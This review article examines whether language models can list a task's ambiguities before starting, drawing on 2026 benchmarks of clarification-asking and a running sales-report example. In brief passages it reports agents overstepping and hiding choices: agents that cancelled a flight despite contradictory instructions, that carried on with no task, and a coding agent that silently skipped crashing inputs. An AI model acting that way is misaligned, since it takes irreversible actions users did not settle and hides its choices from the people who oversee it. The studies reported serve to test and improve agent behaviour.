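# Can a language model predict where a task will become ambiguous before it starts?

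## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) with tools that let it act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code, calling other software and sending messages to other agents as examples of such actions. People give agents tasks with many steps, and the instructions seldom settle every choice the agent will face. If a model could identify the unsettled choices before it started, the person could settle them all at once and then leave the agent to work. Researchers began measuring how well models do this only recently, mostly in 2026.

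A decision point is a place in a task where the agent must choose between options that lead to different results, and the instructions don't settle which to choose. An advance list is the set of decision points and ambiguities that a model identifies before it starts the task.

Such a list matters most for long tasks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines these as tasks of dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence, where a person is available to answer questions but asking has drawbacks. Each question interrupts the person's other work and stops the job until the reply comes, and too many questions reduce trust in the agent. Not asking also has drawbacks, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant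 fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have saved that work, and the same answer can be worth far less when it arrives late.

Agents already stop to ask questions. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its programming agent, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Claude classified 35% of the stops as offering the user a choice between approaches and 13% as clarifying a vague or incomplete request. An advance list of ambiguities might have covered many of those. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and an agent can do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption in that time.

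### One request with three open points

Suppose that on 10 May a sales manager asks an agent to "report last quarter's sales by region". The agent can search the company's database. The request leaves at least three things open, although it looks complete.

The word "quarter" is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable reader can take it in more than one way. If a company's fiscal year begins on 1 February, "last quarter" could mean January to March on the calendar or February to April in the accounts. A careful reader can spot this without opening any files. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of looking up company figures, mix-ups over periods accounted for 43% of agents' errors, and agents made them even on questions that named the fiscal quarter. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collects 173 financial questions that each have two correct answers. For example, Meta's operating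 income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps segment, and someone who asks for "operating income" could want either.

The agent then opens the database and finds two tables of sales. One counts a sale on the day the customer orders, the other on the day the company sends the invoice, and the regional totals differ. The agent could not have learned this from the request. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated food-delivery company with 235 tables. It left out tables that contradict one another to keep the right answers clear, and the consultants who helped with the design called this the biggest difference from their customers' real systems.

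Agents still misinterpreted records. One task depended on who counted as a member on the day an offer went out. In twenty-four failing runs, the agent used contract dates to determine membership. But members whose card payments failed lost their benefits after seven days, while their contracts stayed on record for weeks. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got it right, by working through the billing history and checking the result against orders.

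In that task, the data held the answer, so a careful agent did not need to ask anyone. The sales example is harder because only the manager knows which table the company reports from. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, call this kind of problem a blocker, which they define as a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent cannot correctly resolve without outside information. Pu and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, where a request leaves out information that the task needs. The sales request is ambiguous because "quarter" has two readings, and it is underspecified because it doesn't name a table.

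The task also leaves open whether to subtract refunds from sales. Some runs of the agent do and others don't, and none of the finished reports mentions the choice, so a person discovers it only by comparing several reports. An accountant could have asked from the wording alone whether "sales" meant gross or net. If the agent subtracts refunds, it must also choose which period to subtract them from, since a customer may buy in March and return the goods in April. As *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) notes, a refund discovered after a period ends can change that period's figure if the company's approved definition allows restatement.

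Unstated choices like these also arise well outside sales reports. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has in effect decided that the skipped inputs do not matter, and the researcher who accepts the code may never know. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected nearly 5,000 analyses from AI analysts given the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. On a question about television news and political views, analyses that had passed an audit differed even in the direction of the effect they found. The paper traces the spread to choices such as how many other variables to control for and how to pool survey years. Some of the spread came from the study's design, which used four different models and told some of the analysts to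 look for support for the hypothesis.

With two options each for the quarter, the table and refunds, the manager could receive any of eight reports, each correct on some reading.

### Noticing, locating, predicting and asking

To handle the sales request well, a model has to do four things that people often confuse. It has to judge whether the request is ambiguous. It has to identify "quarter" as the ambiguous word. It has to predict problems that the wording does not show, for example that the company may keep more than one record of sales. And it has to ask the manager a question whose answer resolves the ambiguity.

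A model can detect that a task is ambiguous without being able to locate the ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on clear and ambiguous requirements for computer programs. The most sensitive approach caught over 96% of the ambiguous ones, but about half of the requirements that models flagged were clear. Models rarely identified where the ambiguity lay in more than 23% of cases. A model that flags nearly every requirement will miss few ambiguous ones, but it won't show the manager which word to fix.

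Locating an ambiguity does not show that a model can predict one either, because the two tasks require different knowledge. A model locates an ambiguity by examining text it already has. It needs a sense of how company databases usually look to predict the clash between the two tables, and some knowledge of its own behaviour to predict the refund problem.

A model that notices ambiguity does not always ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on general-knowledge questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous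 questions.

That reluctance depends very much on the set-up. Wang and colleagues gave models an explicit option to question a simulated user. GPT-5 used it on nearly every item but reached the intended answer only 20.2% of the time, compared with 95.4% when it was given the intended meaning. The newer Claude Sonnet 5, tested on a smaller sample, asked about the right kind of ambiguity 98% of the time and got 44% of the answers right. The simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so these figures probably understate what an ordinary conversation would achieve. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found that, with prompting alone, their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

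### What makes an advance list good

A good list names the points that really arise. The measure of this is recall:

recall = real open points on the list ÷ all real open points

It should also name little else, which precision measures:

precision = real open points on the list ÷ all entries on the list

Suppose the agent's list for the sales report has six entries: the quarter, refunds, currency, file format, chart colours and rounding. If the real open points are the quarter, the table and refunds, the agent has identified two of the three, a recall of 67%. Two of its six entries are real open points, a precision of 33%.

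A model can raise its recall by listing everything it can think of, but the person then has more to read. Trinh and colleagues apply the same two measures, precision and recall, to the questions an agent asks. In their example, a task has five blockers, and an agent that uncovers four of them with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. They combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are high. In this example it is 14.5%.

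Both measures count every point equally, though some matter more than others. If the company's fiscal year matches the calendar year, the question about "quarter" is fair, but the answer changes nothing. To test how much missing information matters, Pu and colleagues removed a piece of information from a task, ran agents on what was left, and sorted the gaps by what happened. A gap is outcome-critical if the agents always fail without the information, divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different states, and benign if the agents reliably fill it in themselves. An advance list is useful when it includes outcome-critical or divergent gaps.

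Someone also has to establish which points in the task are really ambiguous. Researchers who plant the gaps themselves, as Trinh and colleagues did, already know where they are. Finding variation that no one planted, such as a model subtracting refunds only some of the time, takes repeated attempts at the same task.

### Why the same model can choose differently twice

A run is one complete attempt at a task by a model; some papers call it a rollout or a trajectory. Two runs of one model on the same request can diverge because the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word-piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this puts "net sales" into an agent's working notes, those words become part of the model's input, and it tends to continue in line with them. Outside conditions, such as web search results, can also differ between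 runs.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ruled out the outside conditions by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each. They mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they passed to the tools were less similar, at 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks. The first difference came within the first two steps in 60% of cases, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports similar results from 8,000 runs. On identical inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2.

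Many such differences are harmless, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome and consistency of path as separate measures. In Yagubyan's tasks, the variation in details did not predict failure. But in a sales report, a difference in one detail can change every figure, because a single condition in a database query determines whether refunds are subtracted from the total.

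Many of the experiments score agents by pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Suppose the manager wants refunds subtracted, and the agent gets everything else right but subtracts them in half its runs. The agent has an 87.5% chance of passing, but the manager has a 50% chance of getting the right report from a single run. The chance that all three runs are right is 12.5%.

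The gap is also large in practice. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, and on all ten attempts on about 36%. It therefore had mixed results on roughly two tasks in five. The paper attributes such unreliability to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task and variation in the agent's behaviour. Pass@3 is a reasonable measure of an agent's capability, but it hides the kind of inconsistency that an advance list is meant to expose.

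### Two opposed expectations

One might expect a model to recognize its own habits and so predict its own choices, including whether to subtract refunds. Reber and colleagues review an established line of research on whether models can recognize what they know and describe their own tendencies. A model that can do so should be able to warn the manager that it usually subtracts refunds, or that its choice varies.

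The opposite expectation is that a model cannot know what it has not yet seen or computed. The two sales tables are the clearest example. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of database tasks. With full access to the databases, it asked about 61% of the blockers. With only the task description and the option to ask, it asked about 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because the description often contained both conflicting statements.

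The argument may also extend to refunds. Before a run starts, there is no choice for the model to look up, so it would have to estimate how its runs will divide without carrying them out. Reber and colleagues studied this directly in forecasting. They defined a crux as a factual question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. A crux is therefore a property of the whole set of runs, not of any single run. When models listed cruxes in advance, their lists matched the actual disagreements poorly.

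## Ambiguity that can be seen in the wording of a request

A model has its best chance of listing ambiguities well before it starts when they lie entirely in the wording of the request, as with "last quarter" in the sales request. Researchers have also studied this case the longest. In 2020 Min and colleagues released AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that lists the possible readings of each ambiguous one. According to Su and Cardie, it showed that over half the questions in a widely used collection had several plausible answers. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. A wrong guess about such a question wastes one reply, but most experiments from 2025 and 2026 give the model a task, where a wrong guess can produce a wrong program or an irreversible action.

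### Four kinds of ambiguous requirement

To plant ambiguities, researchers usually take clear requests and make them worse. For *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, they took 1,304 short programming tasks and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one in four ways:

- A word has several meanings (lexical ambiguity). A request to keep the strings that contain a "pattern" could refer to exact characters or to a template that matches many strings.
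- The grammar allows several readings (syntactic ambiguity). In "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word could refer to the sorted list or the original one.
- A phrase has several meanings (semantic ambiguity). After a program removes "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, the result could be 1, 2, 3 or just 1, 3.
- The text omits a necessary detail (vagueness). "Return the product of the digits" could mean all the digits or only the odd ones.

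The paper counts a requirement as ambiguous only if it has two plausible readings, I and J, that lead to different behaviour. This means that F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x) for at least one input x, where F_I(x) is the output that reading I requires for x.

The example about digits also shows a weakness in the data. The original task was to find the product of the odd digits, and the rewrite dropped the word "odd". Few readers would suspect that a word was missing, so a model that labels the rewrite clear loses credit for a sensible judgement.

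Five models released in 2023 and 2024 then judged whether each requirement was ambiguous and explained why. GPT-4 sorted the replies into four levels: those that missed the ambiguity, those that detected it without finding its source, those that located the ambiguous words, and those that also offered possible readings or a choice for the user. Claude 3.5 noticed between 94% and 100% of the ambiguous requirements, depending on the type of ambiguity and the set of tasks. Between 25% and 70% of its replies reached one of the top two levels. The paper's lower figure for locating the ambiguity, rarely above 23%, excludes replies that reached the top level.

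### Why 50% precision can mean nothing

Whether a precision of around 50% means the models' warnings were informative depends on what share of the requirements were ambiguous. In one set of tasks, each type of ambiguity had 164 ambiguous requirements and 164 clear ones. A program that flagged all 328 without reading them would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 164 ÷ 328, or 50%.

For words with several meanings, Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every requirement. The reported rates imply that it flagged 159 of the 164 ambiguous requirements (97%) and about 154 of the 164 clear ones (94%), so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4's warnings were somewhat more informative. It flagged 79% of the ambiguous requirements and about 64% of the clear ones, but its precision was only 55%.

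Precision also changes with the mix of requests, even if the model behaves in exactly the same way. If *a* is the share of requests that are ambiguous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear requests that the model flags, then:

precision = recall × *a* ÷ (recall × *a* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *a*))

If only one requirement in ten were ambiguous, GPT-4's precision would fall to 12% even with its two flagging rates unchanged. So it is safer to compare how often a model flags ambiguous requests with how often it flags clear ones.

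Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers prepared the clear versions by removing worked examples of inputs and outputs, and such examples can resolve this kind of doubt. Many of the true alarms were also of little use. When the wording became ambiguous, the models' success rate on the first attempt fell by about a sixth on average, so they usually arrived at the intended reading without help. Ambiguity did make them less consistent. When GPT-4 wrote several programs for the same ambiguous requirement, 28% of the pairs gave different test results, compared with 14% for clear requirements.

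### Recognizing ambiguity without mentioning it

Models also flag clear general-knowledge questions as ambiguous, at rates that depend heavily on the model. Su and Cardie used 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and 425 clear ones. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and about 52% of the clear ones to be ambiguous, while GPT-4 flagged only 15% and 6%. The same model family as GPT-4 flagged nearly two-thirds of the clear programming requirements, so a model's threshold for calling something ambiguous shifts with the subject and the instructions.

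GPT-4.1 often called questions ambiguous even after their ambiguity had been resolved. AmbigQA includes questions rewritten to allow only one reading, and GPT-4.1 called about 52% of them ambiguous, the same share as for questions that had been clear from the start. A person who answers every entry on a model's list and then asks for a new list could expect to see many of the old entries again.

Models also differ from people in the kind of ambiguity they report. They tended to point out that two things had the same name. They pointed out unclear scope much less often than people did. Scope means which level or part of something the question concerns, and it was unclear in the question about Meta's operating income.

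When Su and Cardie simply gave GPT-4.1 the questions to answer, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made most models even less likely to ask. When GPT-4o was told to look for ambiguity, the passages lowered its detection rate from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. If so, attaching a long briefing to a task could make a model less likely to notice what the briefing doesn't specify.

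### Vague software tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the same abilities on longer tasks. They started with 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged detailed enough to solve. GPT-4o summarized each report, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out what a programming agent would need to fix it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

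In one experiment, agents received either a full report or a summary and could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. A good agent would ask questions only when given a summary.

The table shows how often models flagged or asked about unclear and clear requests in three of the studies. The larger the difference between the last two columns, the better the model distinguished unclear requests from clear ones.

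| Study | Model and instructions | Unclear requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, words with several meanings | Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% |
| | GPT-4 | 79% | 64% |
| Su and Cardie | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% |
| | GPT-4 | 15% | 6% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 82% | 3% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B, strong encouragement | 94% | 93% |
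| | Qwen 3 Coder, any of the instructions | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did well, but the test was easy in one respect, since the summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full reports. Real vague reports tend to contain more code and error messages than these summaries. Even so, most of the other models did surprisingly badly. Encouraging models to ask questions had unpredictable effects. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, while DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger.

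A second experiment measured how much asking questions helped. The researchers required the agent to ask questions and told it that the user had hidden details. Success rates rose by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone. A 74% gain would take an agent from solving 20% of the tasks to about 35%. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, and Llama reached 54%. The simulated user was unusually helpful, because it also knew which files needed changing. The agent had also been told that information was missing, so the result does not show that agents would have noticed the gap themselves.

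Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and the Claude Sonnet models about four, yet Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen. Claude explored the code first and asked only what it could not find there, while Qwen asked immediately, including about details already in the files. A list of questions written from the request alone will also include some that the files answer, because the model cannot tell which those are.

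### Agents that carry on regardless

Newer models still struggle with unclear instructions when they use tools to complete a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. To pass, an agent must complete the unchanged task and either refuse the changed one or ask for clarification. An agent that always asks or never asks scores zero.

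In one group of pairs, the change removes a detail that the task needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 69% of these, GPT-5.5 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 55%. In another group, the change makes the requested action ambiguous, and results were worse. GLM-5 did best with 53%, Opus 4.7 passed 50%, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 33%. Lack of skill does not explain these scores, because even where GPT-5.5 had completed the clear version, it held back on the ambiguous version only 37% of the time. Each group has 30 to 39 pairs, and every model tried each task once, so differences of a few points mean little.

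The agents often went ahead even when the request contradicted itself. When sound tasks were paired with contradictory ones, the agents completed 90% of the sound tasks on average but held back on only 41% of the contradictory ones. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A list of ambiguities made in advance would have been most useful there, because the conflict was already in the text before the models cancelled the flight.

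In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the entire task description with "xxxx". They used situations from the middle of jobs in three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop) and kept the record of earlier actions, the current situation and the list of available actions. They told the models to think first and then either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. In some responses, a model acknowledged that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

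The agents had joined partway through a job, so they could take clues from the earlier actions. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when those actions suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but only 29% of the time when they left a real choice open. Requesting a list before work begins avoids this influence, because the model has no earlier actions to continue.

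But an agent can state its task correctly and still not follow it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to restate its task before each action. In one example, the model wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then it put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An agent could likewise write "check which quarter the manager means" on its list and then assume the calendar quarter. Somebody has to resolve the entries on the list before the agent starts and put the answers in its instructions.

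### Requesting the list outright

Models seldom raise ambiguities unprompted, so a person who wants a list of them in advance has to ask for one. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) suggest in *ClarEval* how well such a request might work. They made 2,250 ambiguous versions of programming problems by removing the goal, removing conditions or replacing precise terms with loose ones. They then told eleven programming agents to ask questions whenever a request was unclear. In their first replies, the agents covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed settling and 54% to 66% of the missing technical details. GPT-5-Coder did best on both.

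These are respectable levels of recall for one reply, but many of the gaps were obvious. One request reads "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." All the requests were also ambiguous, so an agent could question everything without being penalized.

A follow-up can help a model find more of the missing details. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of them in its first reply and recovered 95% over the whole conversation. Some agents got worse, however. The programming tool Aider, running on GPT-5, fell from 59% to 40%. If a model can use the answers well, a second list written after the person answers the first should catch details that the first missed.

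The gaps in this test mattered far more than those in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when given the missing information and 9% without it. A model can often guess which of two readings a person intended, but it cannot recover a goal the person never stated. A list of likely ambiguities made before a task starts should therefore rank missing information above words with two meanings.

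### A check before any code exists

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a working system that makes something close to an advance list of ambiguities before writing code to analyse particle collider data. A model reads the description of the analysis and picks out at most three risky phrases. For each one, it outputs an explanation of the problem, a question and two possible readings, one of them recommended. If a description requires "exactly one lepton", for instance, the question might be whether that means one from electrons and muons combined or one of either kind counted separately.

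In the first test, six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each read the same description ten times, producing 172 warnings in total. The researchers, with help from ChatGPT, judged 38 of them useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off-target. A warning was partly useful if it identified a relevant choice but the question about it was poor, or if the description had already settled the question. Qwen2.5 did better at the larger size, with 17 useful warnings out of 30 at 72 billion parameters and one out of 29 at 7 billion. The most common subject was the order in which to apply selection rules, and none of the 42 warnings about it was useful.

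A later test gave a newer model, Qwen3-32B, seven descriptions and instructed it to discard anything they already settled. Of its 208 warnings, 143 still concerned settled choices, 47 identified real open ones, 11 were sensible cautions about the physics, and 7 offered alternatives with no basis in the material. Precision was about 23%, or 28% with the cautions included. The model rarely invented problems, but it mostly flagged ones that the text had already resolved, much as GPT-4.1 did with the rewritten questions.

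Limiting the list to three entries made it easier to read, but the model then had to choose which points to include, and in one description it missed more of them. The researchers had identified six open points in that description, all about which particle jets to include in a step. Without the limit, the model listed about eight entries per run and found 3.8 of the six on average. With the limit, it found at most 1.8 per run, naming the same two points repeatedly and never mentioning the other four.

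The same description also led to an error that a check for ambiguous wording could easily miss. It asked for a plot covering a certain range of masses, but the model that wrote the code also used that range to discard data. It did this in nine of ten runs, which kept 1,205 collision events, while the tenth kept 1,777. A larger model made the mistake in all ten runs. The error disappeared in ten new runs after the researchers rewrote the description to say which range to use for selection. The original wording was reasonably clear, and the error came from how these models habitually read it.

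A list made from the text alone thus covers much of what the text leaves open, but it also includes many points that the text settles. It is still useful to someone who knows the job well. The sales manager can cross out an unnecessary question about currency in a few seconds, while a missing question about the quarter could spoil the whole report. But the list would be a poor basis for letting the agent decide by itself when to ask, because the agent would interrupt the manager about points that the request had already settled.

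## Ambiguity that appears only once work has begun

A model can't find the clash between the two tables by reading the sales request, however carefully, because the clash exists only in the data. Even after opening the database, the agent can't tell that the choice of table matters until it adds up a region's sales in both.

Other questions arise from the agent's earlier choices. Suppose the agent can use either an invoice table, which records foreign sales in local currency, or an order table, which is already in dollars. An agent must decide whether to convert at the exchange rate on the invoice date or at the end of the quarter only if it chooses the invoice table. A complete list of ambiguities written in advance would have to cover both branches, and the number of branches grows with every open choice.

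### The qualification problem

AI researchers faced a version of this difficulty long before language models existed. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) describes it for programs that decide what to do by logical deduction. To deduce that an action will work, such a program needs a rule listing the conditions for success. A rule for crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, must require that the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and that they fit each other. People can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. This difficulty, called the qualification problem, is that no practical list covers everything an action's success depends on.

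McCarthy also showed how a list of conditions can become absurd. In the puzzle *Missionaries and Cannibals*, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, then objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording rules out none of these ideas. A model that lists everything a request leaves open can be as unhelpful as this solver.

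McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing it knows implies that the oars are missing, it concludes that the boat is usable. A new fact can overturn that conclusion, whereas in standard logic adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, which by convention mentions everything relevant, but McCarthy wrote that in life it is only a conjecture. A cautious program could therefore make a plan and, before acting, look for facts that might change it.

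An agent that uses the first sales table it finds has in effect assumed that there is no other. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. The same limit applies to the choices a task leaves open, so nobody can guarantee that a list of them made before the work starts is complete. An incomplete list can still be good, and only experiments can show how much a model misses in practice.

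### A test built around hidden gaps

The most relevant experiment uses HiL-Bench, the test of blockers by Trinh and colleagues. Trained specialists planted three to five blockers in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, taken from existing tests with complete instructions. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the time limit in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people would count differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

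The specialists could edit the code, the databases and the background documents as well as the instructions. Each blocker had to meet seven criteria:

- It could plausibly arise in real work.
- The agent cannot complete the task correctly without resolving it.
- It has a single, exact resolution.
- The agent cannot guess the answer or find it by trying possibilities. This excludes common defaults, such as three retries.
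- Resolving it does not reveal the answer to another blocker.
- The answer appears nowhere in the material available to the agent.
- It grows out of the existing task and does not add a requirement that nobody would expect.

The researchers also checked the finished tasks by running models on them. A task was acceptable only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied.

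Agents can question a simulated colleague through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to compare each question with the task's blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". The tool rejects very broad questions, and one question can resolve at most one blocker. By human judgement, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

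The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of the agent's questions. The agent in the earlier example, which found four of five blockers with 50 questions, scores 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 44%. An agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 33%.

That ranking makes sense for an agent that interrupts someone 50 times, but less sense for a list written in advance. A manager could skim 50 entries in a few minutes and would probably rather see four of the five real problems than only one. In these tasks, a single unresolved blocker is also enough to make the result wrong.

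The table gives the main results. The first two numeric columns show pass@3, first when the agent had every answer and then when it had to ask for what it needed.

| Tasks | Model | All answers supplied | Agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
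| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On average, the GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although a task has nearly four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most of them did not address a blocker. Trinh and colleagues suggest that recall was lower on software tasks because models have learned so much general programming practice that they fill gaps with familiar patterns. A database question more often depends on a company's own definitions, so a gap is easier to recognize.

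Much of the fall in pass@3 comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts would then succeed about 36% of the time, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39%.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% on the public leaderboard for the test that Trinh and colleagues built, apparently on pass@3 for both kinds of task together. Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But on the leaderboard, the newest models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6. An agent can hardly pass without resolving every blocker, so these models must be finding many more blockers during the work.

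### What a model can find from the description alone

All those scores come from agents that could explore. As mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when Trinh and colleagues stopped it from inspecting the tables, looking up the company's definitions or running queries. In tasks with four blockers each, that would mean finding about 0.4 blockers per task on average, down from about 2.4.

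Both conditions used the same model and the same simulated colleague. Opus 4.6 could recognize many of these blockers and ask about them, but only after seeing the data. For these tasks, a list written in advance is therefore limited mainly by missing information, and better reasoning about the same description can only partly make up for that.

Most of the loss was in missing information and ambiguous requests. One database question asks for "overcrowded" schools. The word clearly needs a definition, but the database might contain one, perhaps as a column that marks overcrowded schools. An agent has to search the tables and documents to learn that no definition exists. A model can suspect a gap from the description alone, but it can't tell whether the files fill it. It will ask many unnecessary questions if it asks about every such word, and miss the real gaps if it assumes the files have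 the answers.

Performance fell least on contradictions. For example, one request requires patients to be both middle-aged and geriatric, and a model can detect this conflict without a database because the two age groups don't normally overlap.

The 11% figure can't be taken as the share of problems that models can foresee in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues deliberately designed blockers that surface during exploration, partly to stop agents from asking all their questions at the start. A typical request also contains ambiguities that are plain from the wording, like "last quarter", and gaps that a sensible guess can fill.

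The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of task. The result could be different for software, where contradictions make up 31% of the blockers, compared with 13% in the database tasks. The leaderboard has no description-only results for newer models, and no one seems to have published a replication. Newer models score better with full access, but those scores don't measure how much they could predict from the description alone.

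The instructions matter too. Opus 4.6 was trying to complete a task and could choose to ask questions. Someone who wants an advance list of ambiguities would request one, and the model might then mention "overcrowded" even if it expected to find a definition later. Recall would probably rise above 11%, but precision could fall. The paper doesn't report precision for the description-only condition, so there is no baseline for comparison.

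### The moment when the evidence appears

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision time, *t\**, as the first point at which an agent has decisive evidence about whether it can properly complete the task. A model could in principle list a problem in advance if *t\** falls before the first action, but it would have to guess if *t\** falls later.

They took feasible tasks from two existing tests, one of work at a computer's command line and one of customer service for a shop, and changed them so that the agent ought to stop. There are three kinds of blocked task:

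- In an infeasible task, something necessary is absent. A customer might want to exchange an item that is not in the order. The evidence is in the request or the starting state.
- In an ambiguous task, the requirements conflict or say too little. A customer might want to modify an item and also keep the order cancellable, which the shop's system doesn't allow. The evidence is in the request.
- In a trap, the material looks usable at first, and the problem appears only during the work. An order might turn out to belong to a different customer from the one named.

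The original tasks stay in the test, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. To get full credit on a blocked task, the agent must identify the real problem, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. In HiL-Bench, an agent that asks a question gets an answer and carries on, but in the shop tasks, asking the customer can't remove the problem.

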